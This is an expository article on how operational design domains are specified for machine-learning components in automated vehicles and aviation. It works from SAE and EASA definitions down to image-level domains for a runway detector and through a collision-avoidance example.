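# Specifying the operational design domain of a machine-learning component: from the whole system to the model

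## What an operational design domain is, and why a learned component raises a new question

An operational design domain (ODD) is a statement of the conditions under which a technical system has to work as intended. For an automated vehicle, it might list the roads the vehicle may use, the weather and light it can handle, and its top speed. An ODD matters because nobody can show that a machine is safe in all conditions. Under guidance from the University of York on autonomous vehicles, a developer has to show that the vehicle drives safely inside the defined conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state, either by handing control to a human driver or by bringing itself to a condition of minimal risk. A developer who cannot show that the vehicle is safe enough inside the defined conditions may have to narrow them.

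Engineers developed this way of thinking for whole vehicles and aircraft. But these machines increasingly have parts whose behaviour comes from machine learning, in which a program adjusts a mathematical model until it fits a set of examples. One typical part is a camera-based detector of pedestrians or runways. Does such a part need its own ODD? If so, how do engineers derive it from the vehicle's ODD?

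### From driving modes to operating conditions

The term comes from road vehicles. In January 2014 SAE International, a standards body for the vehicle and aerospace industries, issued J3016, which sorts driving automation into six levels, from none (Level 0) to full (Level 5). The first version described the circumstances of use in terms of "driving modes", which are types of driving such as merging onto an expressway or crawling through a traffic jam. The revised edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2016), used "operational design domain" instead for many of those uses, but still included driving modes among the conditions that an ODD may contain. SAE International (2021) advised against using "driving mode" at all, on the grounds that it is imprecise and leaves out many of the conditions that characterise an ODD.

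An operational design domain is now defined as the conditions for which a driving automation system, or one of its features, is "specifically designed". These include environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road characteristics. *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British Standards Institution's vocabulary, traces this wording to the June 2018 edition of J3016.

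A "feature" is one function at one level of automation, such as a system that drives by itself in motorway traffic jams. SAE International gives the example of a vehicle that operates only on a particular military base, only in daylight and at no more than 25 miles per hour. Each feature has exactly one ODD, which can include many variables, and the feature works as designed only when all of them meet their criteria at once. A Level 5 system has no operating limits beyond those of a competent human driver.

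In practice, the boundary of an ODD is less sharp than this suggests. Another of SAE's examples is a motorway feature whose ODD requires clearly visible lane lines. Where the lines have faded over a short stretch, the feature can keep operating by using a digital map or following the car ahead, and SAE does not necessarily count such a brief change as leaving the ODD. If the lines disappear for longer, the feature asks the human to take over. SAE also notes that a manufacturer may set the boundary for business reasons, such as revenue or risk management, as well as technical ones.

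An ODD is therefore a design decision, and the world need not respect it. The conditions that a deployed system may actually meet, whether or not anyone designed for them, go by the name of target operational domain, a term from the road standard ISO 34503. Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, treat it as something that nobody can fully specify and that one can picture as a superset of the ODD. Designers then have two jobs: to bring the ODD as close to the target domain as they can, and to make sure that the system stays switched off everywhere else. (The picture of one set inside the other is a little tidy. A shuttle built for snow may spend its working life in Lisbon.)

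### One term, three objects

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adapted SAE's definition in the second issue of its concept paper on machine-learning applications. EASA kept the wording close to the original but applied the ODD to a smaller unit, the "AI/ML constituent". This is a bounded group of hardware and software that contains one or more learned models and the ordinary processing around them. EASA uses a separate term, operational domain (OD), for the operating conditions of the whole AI-based system.

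EASA uses the term OD for the system because aircraft designers have always recorded operating conditions, but less formally than a learned system requires. It adds a separate ODD at a lower level because the system's description is too coarse for choosing data and training a model.

A third usage comes from *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023), which grew out of an industry effort to write an aviation standard. The paper defines the OD as a specification of all foreseeable operating conditions in which the finished product should fulfil its missions, and an ODD as the part of the OD that engineers assign to a lower layer of the design. Under these definitions, a subsystem, the constituent inside it and each model inside that constituent all have their own ODDs.

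The difference matters when an engineer reports that "the ODD includes fog". In SAE's sense, this means the car can drive in fog. In EASA's sense, it means the learned unit works correctly on what its sensors deliver in fog. A car could satisfy the first claim and fail the second, for instance if radar takes over from the camera whenever visibility drops. As Kaakai and colleagues use the term, the statement has no definite meaning until the engineer names the layer. It is therefore safer to name the level each time: a system-level ODD for the whole system or vehicle function (EASA's OD), a constituent-level ODD for the learned unit with its surrounding processing, and a model-level ODD for a single learned model.

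### Parameters, ranges and the box they span

Engineers describe any operational design domain by its operating parameters. Each parameter is a named quantity with a range of allowed values and, where it matters, a distribution, meaning how often each value occurs. Kaakai and colleagues sort these parameters into environmental parameters outside the product, such as air temperature, rain or dust; operational parameters inside it, such as altitude, speed or pitch angle; and system health parameters, which specify whether the system must keep working with, for example, a failed sensor.

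Together, the ranges span a box with one dimension per parameter. The domain is usually smaller than this box because the parameters depend on each other.

An invented example shows how. A shuttle carries workers around a factory site. Its ODD has two parameters: speed v, from 0 to 10 metres per second, and visibility s, from 10 to 50 metres. The shuttle takes one second to react and then brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared, so it needs v + v²/5 metres to stop. Its designers want it always to be able to stop within the distance it can see. The domain is then the set of pairs (v, s) for which

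0 ≤ v ≤ 10, 10 ≤ s ≤ 50 and v + v²/5 ≤ s.

With 10 metres of visibility, the shuttle may travel at no more than 5 metres per second, and it may reach full speed only when visibility is at least 30 metres. The values v = 9 and s = 12 are each within their allowed range, but the pair is outside the domain because the shuttle would need about 25 metres to stop. Checking each range separately would wrongly accept this pair.

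The missing corner takes up about 11 per cent of the rectangle, but real domains have many parameters. If a domain had twenty, in ten pairs that each lost a corner of this size, only about 30 per cent of the box would remain. If test cases were spread evenly through the whole box, most of them would cover situations that the system is never supposed to be in.

Aircraft designers call the same thing the flight envelope, the set of combinations of altitude and airspeed at which an aircraft has to function. Kaakai and colleagues draw it as an irregular hexagon. When they select the part that concerns take-off, they exclude one corner of the resulting box, an aircraft at rest at 15,000 feet, because no runway is that high. EASA likewise provides for ranges that depend on the value of another parameter, both in the OD and in the constituent-level ODD.

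### How a domain travels down a design

In EASA's scheme, a system that uses machine learning consists of subsystems, at least one of which contains an ML constituent. The constituent consists of items, the smallest pieces of hardware or software that engineers develop as units. At least one item contains a learned model. The others use no machine learning and prepare the model's input or process its output.

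The system that Cappi and colleagues study helps an aircraft land by sight, and an ML constituent within it estimates the aircraft's position relative to the runway in three stages. First, a learned detector draws a box around the runway in the camera image. A second stage locates the runway's four corners within that box, and the last stage calculates the aircraft's position from the corners by conventional means. The detector only takes in an image and outputs a rectangle, so it has no separate information about the landing.

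In conventional engineering, engineers pass requirements down such a structure step by step. They start from what the product must do, assign each subsystem a share, and refine that share until a programmer or circuit designer can build to it. They record which higher requirement each lower one serves, so that a reviewer can follow the chain in either direction. They pass down the operating conditions along with the requirements. In the take-off example of Kaakai and colleagues, the aircraft has its full flight envelope, an ML-based subsystem covers the take-off regime at the bottom of that envelope, and the constituent covers speeds from Mach 0 to 0.4 (Mach 1 is the speed of sound) and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above.

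The model's domain starts at sea level because the designers in the example have too few records of take-offs from lower altitudes to train on. Conventional software would not have required this restriction, since a programmer with a formula could enter minus 1,300 feet and test the result. A learned model has no formula that anyone wrote down, and what it does at minus 1,300 feet depends on the examples it was trained on.

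### What changes when behaviour is learned

A model learns its behaviour from examples called training data. Developers set aside other examples, called test data, to measure how well the finished model performs on cases it was not trained on. Generalisation is the ability to perform well on unseen cases, and EASA's definition requires those cases to come from the same distribution as the training data. An input from a different distribution is called out-of-distribution.

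So a learned component has two boundaries, while a programmed one has only the written boundary of its ODD. Engineers specify the ODD, but nobody specifies the second boundary, a much vaguer one between inputs that resemble the training data and inputs that don't. The two boundaries can differ. For example, if the shuttle's developers collected all their images in summer, the first snowfall would bring out-of-distribution inputs even on a bright morning with 40 metres of visibility, when speed and visibility are both well inside the ODD.

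This gives the ODD a new use. According to Kaakai and colleagues, aviation engineers have long known how to develop an operating domain, and the major change is in going from its description to the data collected for training. EASA wants the constituent-level ODD to guide how data is selected, collected and prepared, and later how inputs are monitored in operation. A condition missing from the ODD description can now be missing from the data too, and the component can then fail to handle it even though no programmer made a mistake.

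It also explains why EASA's definition of an ODD, unlike SAE's, includes the distribution of each parameter as well as its range. Suppose the shuttle's pedestrian detector misses one person in 1,000 in clear air and one in 50 in fog (again, invented figures). If 5 per cent of encounters happen in fog, it misses about 2 people in 1,000 overall. At a site where 40 per cent happen in fog, it misses nearly 9 in 1,000, even though the model and the limits of its domain are the same.

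How much evidence developers must provide for all this depends on the assurance level, a grade of required rigour that rises with the severity of a possible failure. For now, EASA intends to keep learned items out of the two highest assurance levels for aircraft.

A second change is in the inputs. A system specification describes conditions such as fog, dusk or a wet road, but a model that works on camera images receives only pixel values. A colour image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels consists of about six million numbers, none of which is the visibility. Fog may show up as low contrast, but so may dusk or a dirty lens. The shuttle's speed may reach the detector only as a slight blur. Other properties that a system specification has no reason to mention can matter a great deal to the model. EASA therefore expects additional parameters at the level of the constituent, including the brightness and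 contrast of a camera image and the blur that vibration causes.

Cappi and colleagues ran into this. Their system-level ODD was precise about geometry, with numerical limits on the aircraft's distance, angles and attitude during the approach. When they first tried to state the runway detector's domain, they could only describe it as the infinite set of all images that a camera could see during a landing on an extremely large set of runways. They call this version "unexploitable". It is hard to fault as a description, but nobody could use it to decide whether a given collection of images is good enough.

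Engineers have responded in four ways. The first treats the ODD like any other requirement and allocates it downwards, from the system through the constituent to the model. The second holds that for a perception model, one that interprets sensor data such as images, the ODD has to be restated in properties of the input, such as the position, size and contrast of the runway in the picture. The third, common in road transport, keeps the ODD at the level of the vehicle and gives the model requirements on its performance and data. The fourth derives the ODD from recorded data. These views differ on whether anyone can write down the input range of a perception model, whether anyone can show that a written ODD is complete, and whether the system's designers or the model's should give way when the model cannot cover everything the system needs.

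## The view that the domain is allocated from the system down to the model

The idea that a domain should be passed down through the design like any other requirement comes from aviation. EASA and the engineers drafting the industry's standard on machine learning treat an operating domain as a set of requirements. "The aircraft shall be able to take off in a crosswind of 30 knots" has the same form as a requirement on weight or braking distance, so engineers should allocate, refine and trace it in the same way. Kaakai and colleagues rely on established aerospace practice for this, though they concede that engineers understand the step less well when the lower layer is learned.

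The best argument for allocation is that a domain derived from the training data leaves out whatever the data leave out. Suppose a team trains a model on recordings of take-offs from sea level upwards, then writes down the model's domain by looking at the recordings. The domain starts at sea level, the data cover it, and the model passes its tests. But pilots could not rely on the model at Amsterdam Schiphol, where the runways lie about 11 feet below sea level. Nobody could discover this by studying the model, the data or the test results, because all of them have the same gap. The team needs a description of the domain from another source, and the obvious one is the purpose of the aircraft.

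The domain also has to be defined early, because recording flights is expensive and whoever plans the recordings needs a list of conditions before any data exist. EASA accordingly wants applicants (the companies seeking approval) to define the ODD first and collect data in accordance with it. The safety assessment also depends on the link between the aircraft's domain and the learned part's. Engineers work out how a failure of each part would affect the whole aircraft, so they have to make an assumption about when each part works. If nobody has compared the two domains, that assumption may be false even if the analysis contains no error.

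### EASA's scheme, step by step

EASA set out its scheme in Issue 02 of its concept paper, published in March 2024. The paper is guidance that EASA can refer to in individual certification projects. It consists of numbered objectives, many with an outline of how an applicant might meet them.

The applicant starts by listing the people who will use the system and the tasks they will carry out with it, and by deciding what counts as "the system". The applicant then writes the concept of operations, which describes how those people will use the system in practice, much of it through scenarios. EASA defines a scenario as a sequence of actions that responds to a triggering event, in a given environment, to fulfil a task. It wants the scenarios to include cases in which the system is not performing as it should. Each scenario takes place in a particular setting and under particular conditions,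 so the scenarios supply the first operating parameters. The applicant collects these into the OD, which describes the product as a whole.

The applicant then writes down the requirements that the system or subsystem passes to the ML constituent, covering its function, reliability, security and interfaces. Two of these requirements refer to the domain. The constituent must support monitoring of whether it is inside its ODD and detection of out-of-distribution inputs. The ODD therefore has to be precise enough for a machine to check, at least in part, during flight.

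The applicant defines the constituent-level ODD only at this stage. Under EASA's objective DA-03, the applicant lists the ODD's parameters and traces each to the corresponding parameter of the OD "when applicable", because some parameters, such as camera blur, microphone sensitivity and contrast, have no corresponding OD parameter.

EASA then ties data quality requirements to each parameter of the ODD. For the factory shuttle's visibility range of 10 to 50 metres, the developers would have to state how accurately visibility was measured when each picture was taken, at what resolution, where the record came from, whether it is still valid for the period of use, and whether the pictures cover the range in the right proportions. An ODD with twenty parameters requires a lot of this documentation, which supporters of the approach see as its purpose.

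EASA expects experts on the surrounding system and experts on the constituent to review the finished ODD together. They should judge whether the parameters, their ranges and their dependencies are correct and complete, and check that the ODD, the OD and the constituent's functional requirements are consistent with one another.

After that, information has to travel back up. A "derived requirement" is one that arises during design and that engineers cannot always trace to a higher-level requirement. EASA wants applicants to pass every derived requirement to the system's engineers and to the safety assessment. If the constituent's developers find that their model tolerates only a certain amount of blur, for example, the people responsible for the aircraft have to find out whether vibration in the camera mount causes more than that. The name "top-down" is therefore slightly misleading, because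 much of the knowledge comes from the lower levels even though authority runs downwards.

EASA allows the constituent's ranges to be narrower than the system's, so as to limit the design to the area where the model performs as required. It also suggests that applicants could stop refining the ODD once the model or the constituent meets some of its performance requirements. A team whose detector fails in heavy rain could therefore take heavy rain out of the ODD, and the detector would pass. Taken alone, this would mean choosing the conditions to suit the model. But the OD still includes heavy rain, so anyone who follows the trace upwards finds the difference. Without the trace, nothing would show that heavy rain had been removed. This seems to me a fair defence of tracing, though it only works if somebody reads the trace and has the standing to object.

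### Why a model's domain can be equal, larger or smaller

In the take-off example of Kaakai and colleagues, the constituent's domain is

0 ≤ Mach ≤ 0.4 and −1,300 ft ≤ altitude ≤ 15,000 ft,

less one corner, and the model's domain is the part of this from sea level upwards.

The constituent's domain includes a strip 1,300 feet high, about 8 per cent of its altitude range, that the model's domain leaves out. Inside that strip, the constituent still has to do its job by some means other than the model. The strip also changes which cases a tester should count as boundary cases. For example, Mach 0.1 at exactly sea level is on the edge of the model's domain but well inside the constituent's.

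The designers left out the corner because no aircraft takes off from a runway at 15,000 feet, so the product loses nothing. They left out the strip because their archive did not have enough recordings from low-lying airports, and a few more months of recording there might restore it. An engineer who sees only the final outline cannot tell these cases apart, which is another reason to record why each limit is where it is.

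A model's domain need not be smaller than the one above it. If a constituent contains a single model and little else, the two domains may well be identical. Kaakai and colleagues allow a model or constituent to have a larger domain than the system, to make it more robust. Models tend to be least reliable near the limits of their training data, where they have examples on only one side. The shuttle's developers might therefore train its detector on images with visibility down to 7 metres, although the shuttle stops operating at 10 metres. EASA also permits a larger domain, but as an exception, for one or a few ranges.

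Because engineers can move each range separately, the model's domain may be larger than the constituent's in one parameter and smaller in another. If the take-off designers trained their model up to Mach 0.45 but still started its altitude range at sea level, neither domain would contain the other. The model's ODD would then be a subset or superset of the constituent's only for individual parameters.

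### The constituent in the draft standard

EASA expects industry standards to specify which parameters belong in a constituent-level ODD. It has in mind a standard from a joint committee that SAE International and EUROCAE, a European standards body for aviation equipment, created in 2019. SAE numbers the standard ARP6983, and EUROCAE numbers it ED-324.

A presentation of the seventh draft, SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), defines the ML constituent much as EASA does, and adds that engineers treat it as "a single entity for assurance purposes". The constituent can contain several hardware or software items, as in EASA's scheme, or it can be only part of one item, such as a small model inside a larger program. An engineer who allocates a domain to the second kind has to go below the level where conventional allocation ends.

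The committee needed this new unit because reviewers cannot trace requirements to individual parts of a learned model. They can trace the source code of ordinary avionics software back to functional requirements, but a training algorithm sets a model's weights, and nobody can say which requirement each weight serves. Engineers can assign a task, a domain and a level of performance to the model as a whole, but they cannot divide these among its weights. At the level of the constituent, a process built around data and learning therefore replaces conventional system development. Existing standards continue to apply above the constituent, and to the ordinary software and hardware around it.

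The first issue will cover only machine-learning models that are both supervised, meaning that they learn from examples labelled with the right answer, and non-adaptive, meaning that they stop learning before they enter service. Both limits help allocation. Labels give engineers correct answers to test against throughout the domain, and a model that no longer changes cannot drift away from the domain for which they approved it, although conditions in the world can still drift away from that domain.

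The draft also caps the assurance level at C in aircraft, which agrees with EASA's exclusion of the two highest levels, A and B. For air traffic systems on the ground, the draft goes up to AL 3 and SWAL 2, both of which EASA's Issue 02 excludes for now. EASA is even stricter about unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data and which the draft leaves out altogether.

ED-324 is late. EUROCAE once aimed to publish it by the end of 2025. By August 2025, when the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from SAE's first ballot, the target was June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence* page still listed ED-324 as a draft, due on 31 December 2026, with supporting information and use cases to follow in June 2027. The title has also become more modest. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) called it a "process standard", while the current title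 uses the word "considerations".

The delay matters because applicants meanwhile have EASA's objectives but no agreed method for meeting them. According to *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), a paper on hardware for running learned models, regulators will probably recognise ED-324 as a means of compliance, so a company that follows it will have met the corresponding rules.

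### What EASA has changed since 2024

EASA has begun to turn its guidance into rules. On 10 November 2025, in response to the European Union's AI Act, it published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. The terms of reference, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base this work on Issue 02. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, lists the operational domain among the proposal's main subjects. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026.

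On 3 June 2026 EASA also released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper. The changes EASA (2026) announced extend the paper's scope to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error in an environment, and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and knowledge. They also add "advanced automation", where the human user may be remote or absent. Comments closed on 12 August, and in early December EASA still listed the issue as a proposal.

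The scheme will be harder to apply to reinforcement learning. Issue 02 uses the constituent-level ODD mainly to select and check datasets, but a reinforcement-learning model generates much of its own training data by practising. Its developers would have to build the domain into the training environment, usually a simulator, and then show that the model had encountered the whole domain during training.

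### A worked derivation for collision avoidance

EASA tells applicants what to produce but leaves the method largely to them. In *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) propose a method and try it on a complete example. They start from the concept of operations, define the OD, break down the system's functions, define the constituent-level ODD, and then choose the model's inputs and architecture.

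They write the OD as a table, in a format adapted from ISO 34503. Each row names an attribute, marks it as included or excluded, and gives its values and unit. For the constituent-level ODD, they add two columns, one for the distribution of the values and one for the sensor or other source that supplies them.

To initialise the ODD, engineers go through the OD row by row and decide whether each condition matters to the constituent's function. They also sort the attributes into physical ranges and conditions that affect the data's distribution. The paper acknowledges that this sorting depends partly on judgement.

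In the refinement step, engineers adapt the table to what the constituent can perceive. They convert attributes into the quantities that reach the constituent, add sensor characteristics, and look for further concepts that could affect learning. They also search standards and existing datasets for attributes they have missed. Werner and colleagues warn against simply generating the ODD from such a dataset, because the dataset may not represent the constituent's real operating conditions. In the last step, experts validate the result against the applicable standards and, where possible, additional data.

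The example is pyCASX, an experimental system modelled on ACAS X, which warns pilots of an impending mid-air collision and advises them how to avoid it. ACAS X looks up its advice in precalculated tables that are hard to fit on certified aircraft hardware, and pyCASX uses neural networks to compress the tables. It has two ML constituents: VCAS, which advises on climbing and descending, and HCAS, which advises on turning. The OD has 37 rows, which among other things limit the system to altitudes between 10,000 and 66,000 feet, airspeeds up to 600 knots and vertical speeds up to 5,000 feet per minute. Both aircraft must broadcast their positions by radio over at least 20 nautical miles.

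For VCAS, the engineers could drop latitude and longitude, because a conflict between two aircraft looks the same over Spain as over Norway. They dropped terrain as well, since a different system warns of the ground. They kept the flight rules, which influence how pilots behave. Altitude needed conversion, because VCAS depends on the height difference between the aircraft and not on their height above the sea. The table looks 60 seconds ahead, so if one aircraft climbs and the other descends at the maximum rate, the largest difference that matters is

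(5,000 + 5,000) ft/min × 1 min = 10,000 ft,

which is the limit in the VCAS table. The same reasoning accounts for the largest distance in the HCAS table. Two aircraft that approach head-on at 600 knots each cover 20 nautical miles in a minute, or about 122,000 feet.

This example shows an advantage of top-down derivation. If someone later raised the speed limit to 700 knots, an engineer could recalculate the distance as just over 23 nautical miles and see that a radio range of 20 was no longer enough. The engineer could not see this from a range of values taken from a dataset.

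Other entries are less reassuring. The search for further concepts added the pilot's reaction time, which the authors set to zero, as earlier research had done. Read literally, this excludes every human pilot from the ODD. They also set the GPS error to zero. The procedure let reviewers see the reaction-time assumption and object to it, but tracing a value does not ensure that it is correct.

Werner and colleagues compare their HCAS table with an ODD that MLEAP, a research project on approving machine learning in aviation, had written for the related system ACAS Xu. MLEAP's ODD has six parameters: the time until the aircraft lose safe separation, two angles, two speeds and a distance. Werner and colleagues count 16 in theirs, although the table has 18 rows. Some of the additions clearly matter. MLEAP's ODD does not mention the type of aircraft, so a dataset could include helicopters without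 violating it. It also omits how sharply the aircraft can turn, which may affect the best advice.

A more detailed ODD does not necessarily cover more, however. MLEAP's ODD extends to 101 seconds and 185,318 feet, well beyond the limits for HCAS. The comparison also contains an error that supports the authors' case for a column of units. They give MLEAP's speeds in feet per minute, which would limit the aircraft to about 12 knots. The intended unit must be feet per second, which gives a limit of about 711 knots.

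Their most serious criticism is that MLEAP did not specify distributions, which EASA requires. But they filled in their own distribution column only for attributes with a single fixed value, leaving 11 of the 18 HCAS rows blank. They intend to complete these once the data exist. This weakens the top-down argument at an important point, because a distribution specified in advance can show that a dataset is unrepresentative, which is impossible if the distribution is copied from that dataset. They judge that the procedure fully met eight of the eleven requirements they took from EASA's objectives and partly met the other three, including the requirement for a set of ODD parameters.

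The table format cannot make one range depend on another. It could not express the shuttle's rule linking speed to visibility, and it would include the corner that Kaakai and colleagues cut from the take-off domain. EASA wants applicants to record such dependencies, but Werner and colleagues leave them to a later version. They also found EASA unclear on whether an applicant may derive an ODD from collected data, and assumed for their own work that it must be derived from the top down.

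Both pyCASX and the take-off example are favourable cases for this view. Their models receive quantities such as altitude, speed and distance, which already have names and units in the aircraft's requirements, so there is usually something to trace. Camera images often have no such counterpart in the requirements. EASA accepts that applicants using computer vision will have to define some parameters by their meaning, such as the weather or the time of year, and it relies on experts to review them. But an engineer can trace "snow" from the aircraft's domain to the constituent's without anyone having decided which images count as snow. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) went further and acknowledged that it may be difficult to describe the behaviour of learned systems fully by passing requirements down.

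## The view that a perception model's domain must be restated as properties of the image

Cappi and colleagues' study of a runway detector is the main worked example of the view that a camera-based model needs an ODD written in terms of images. The French research programme behind the study began with the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu. According to *LARD 2.0* (Pagetti, Bougacha and colleagues, 2025), by 2022 the team wanted a more challenging case.

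The argument for this view starts from the requirement that inputs in service fit the distribution for which the model was developed. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) calls this an essential prerequisite for guaranteeing performance on unseen data. A runway detector's inputs are images, which depend on the camera, the runway and the light as well as on the aircraft's position and the weather. Two aircraft with identical system-level ODDs but different cameras will give their detectors different images. Checking whether a dataset covers the domain therefore requires knowing what the domain looks like through the detector's camera.

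Cappi and colleagues keep the allocation process of the draft standard ED-324/ARP6983 and start from the system's ODD. They add a step that translates the domain into image properties at the point where the learned part begins.

### The landing cone

The system-level ODD describes where the aircraft may be and which way it may point. Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues (2023), in *LARD*, had derived it from aeronautical standards for a public dataset of runway images, which Cappi and colleagues also use. They call it the generic landing approach cone. It has six parameters:

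| Parameter | Range | Main effect in the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Along-track distance | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles | Size of the runway |
| Vertical path angle | −3.8° to −2.2° | Foreshortening of the runway |
| Lateral path angle | −4° to 4° | Skew, and position left or right |
| Yaw | −10° to 10° | Position left or right |
| Pitch | −8° to 0° | Position up or down |
| Roll | −10° to 10° | Tilt |

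The first three give the aircraft's position relative to the aiming point, a spot on the runway 300 metres beyond the threshold (the line where the landing surface begins). The other three give the aircraft's attitude, with yaw measured from the direction of the runway. The camera sits in the nose and looks straight ahead, so it has the same attitude as the aircraft.

### From the cone to pixels

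Cappi and colleagues translate the cone in three steps. They begin with ordinary camera geometry, which uses two matrices. The extrinsic matrix converts a point on the ground, such as a runway corner, into coordinates centred on the camera. If C is the camera's position and R is the rotation that yaw, pitch and roll produce, a point X becomes

(x, y, z) = R(X − C),

where x is the distance to the right of the line of sight, y the distance below it and z the distance straight ahead. The intrinsic matrix turns these lengths into a position in the image. It contains the focal length f, in pixels, and the optical centre (cx, cy), and it places the point at

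u = cx + f·x/z and v = cy + f·y/z.

When the aircraft faces the runway squarely, points opposite each other on its two edges have the same z, and their values of x differ by the width of the runway. Subtracting one u from the other gives

width in pixels = focal length in pixels × runway width ÷ distance.

A focal length of 3,000 pixels would give a field of view of about 44 degrees on LARD's synthetic images, which are 2,448 pixels wide. At that assumed focal length, a runway 45 metres wide spans about 24 pixels at 3 nautical miles, or 5,556 metres (3,000 × 45 ÷ 5,556), and about 146 pixels at half a nautical mile, or 926 metres. A dataset in which every runway is at least 50 pixels wide would therefore miss the far part of the cone, and a developer could discover this without knowing where any of the pictures came from.

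The angles translate into pixel positions in the same way. If the aircraft is 4 degrees left of the centreline and its nose points another 10 degrees left, the aiming point is 14 degrees right of the line of sight, or about 750 pixels from the centre of the image. With the wings level, the pitch and vertical path ranges keep the aiming point between about 305 pixels above the centre and 200 below it. LARD's images are 2,648 pixels high, so large areas at the top and bottom should contain no runway centres, and Ducoffe and colleagues found almost none there.

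The calculation also depends on runway width, which the cone leaves out. *PASS* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds a landing simulator around airports whose runways range from about 30 metres wide at Mykonos to 61 at Los Angeles. With the assumed camera at 3 nautical miles, these would be 16 and 33 pixels wide. A system engineer has little reason to list runway width, because the approach geometry is the same in both cases, but the detector has to cope with a target about half as wide at Mykonos.

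The choice of camera matters even more. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) describes the second version of LARD, whose images are 1,024 pixels wide and have a field of view of 60 degrees. This gives a focal length of 512 ÷ tan 30°, or about 887 pixels, and the 45-metre runway shrinks from 24 pixels to 7. The aircraft's ODD has not changed, but an image-level ODD written for the first camera would be wrong for the second.

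### What a person looks for

Geometry determines where the runway appears in the image and how large it is, but not what else the image should contain. To specify the rest, Cappi and colleagues ask experts which features people use to recognise a runway, and sort these "concepts" by importance.

Primary concepts are features an object must have to be a runway: a four-sided shape, a clear boundary with the surrounding ground, and the main markings, including the row of stripes behind the threshold that pilots call the piano. Secondary concepts, such as a control tower, parallel taxiways or parked aircraft, support the identification but may be missing. Tertiary concepts, such as the colour of the fields or a nearby lake, should not affect it. Quaternary concepts come from the model's mistakes. If the detector mistakes a motorway for a runway, developers add features of motorways, such as cars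 and a central divider, because their presence should rule out a runway.

Developers can also use the lists to examine a finished model. Some explainability methods estimate which parts of an image led to a detection. If those parts are tyre marks, the model is using a clue that people use too, but it must also work on a clean runway. Cappi and colleagues regard reliance on the colour of the grass as a bias that developers should remove by changing the training data or retraining.

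The lists are hard to apply because what is visible depends on distance. At 3 nautical miles, each pixel of the assumed camera covers about 1.85 metres across the runway, so a painted line narrower than that may not be clearly visible. Requiring visible markings would make a detector reject most distant runways, but dropping the requirement might make it accept a stretch of motorway. Cappi and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest relying on the overall shape and the surrounding airport at long range, and on the detailed markings close up, but they do not say at what distance to switch.

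The concepts are also not quantified. "Clear demarcation" does not specify how much contrast asphalt and grass must have, so it is hard for a dataset to fail the requirement. Measuring brightness and contrast would help, but an image can have ordinary values of both and contain no runway.

### Requirements on the data

In the last step, Cappi and colleagues choose four data quality requirements to attach to the image-level ODD. The source of the images must suit the purpose, so synthetic images must be compared with pictures from a real camera. The data must cover the operating conditions and scenarios in the system-level ODD (completeness) and follow the specified distribution of each parameter (representativeness). The labels must be accurate.

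For example, if the system must land in mist as well as sunshine, engineers translate that condition into ranges of brightness and contrast, then specify how often each value should occur. The frequencies may depend on the airport, since Toulouse and Montreal have different weather. Cappi and colleagues describe this translation but do not carry it out for the landing system, and they give numerical ranges only for the cone.

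They also don't specify how precise the detector must be. Its box has to contain the whole runway plus a margin of "x pixels" on each side, but they give no value for x. A later study on LARD, *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025), quantifies the uncertainty in the position of a detector's boxes, which might help set the margin.

### How the runway ODD shrank

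The first version of the ODD required only that the system permit a landing whenever the aircraft is in the cone. When Cappi and colleagues looked at what the detector would have to do, they added three restrictions:

- The runway must have a piano.
- The aircraft may be in the approach cone of only one runway, although others may be visible.
- The runway must be fully visible in the image.

They judged the next version, the "infinite set of all images," unusable. Later they added a fourth restriction, which limited the domain to clear daylight without clouds or precipitation.

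None of these restrictions came from the airline or the pilot. The second is needed because an object detector can find runways but cannot identify the one on which the aircraft is supposed to land. The detector's developers cannot impose such a limit on their own, because the system's designers asked for landings anywhere in the cone. Cappi and colleagues therefore say that the restrictions must be "fed back to the system level for negotiation", where engineers may change either the operating conditions or the architecture.

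The negotiation matters because the restriction is expensive. At 3 nautical miles the cone is about 780 metres across, so two parallel runways closer together than that have overlapping cones. The first version of LARD used only airports with a single runway, while airports with two or more handle 80 per cent of commercial air traffic, according to Bougacha and colleagues. There is also another way out. EASA describes a landing system by the Swiss company Daedalean that tracks all the hard-surface runways in view and lets the pilot select one, or takes the selection from the flight plan. That system moves the choice out of the detector, so nobody has to exclude parallel runways from the detector's domain. (It too works only by day and in good visibility.)

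The restriction to clear daylight came from the software used to make the training images. Labelling enough real images would have cost too much, so the team generated most of its pictures with Google Earth Studio, a tool for making animations from satellite imagery. The tool could not produce bad weather or realistic night scenes. Cappi and colleagues did not consider this limitation critical, but they had to carry it up to the system-level ODD of the aircraft's landing system.

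A landing system limited to clear days would still be useful. Ducoffe and colleagues point out that aircraft can already land automatically in bad weather, using equipment that is costly and reduces the number of landings per hour, and that most landing accidents of non-commercial aeroplanes happen in good weather.

Cappi and colleagues later added Microsoft Flight Simulator, which can generate other weather and lighting, and wrote that this made the restriction obsolete. That seems premature. The simulator removes the obstacle to making a dataset with rain, but someone still has to show that the simulated rain resembles real rain and that the detector can handle it. The second version of LARD uses two flight simulators but still includes only optimal weather, partly because its other image sources cannot depict anything else.

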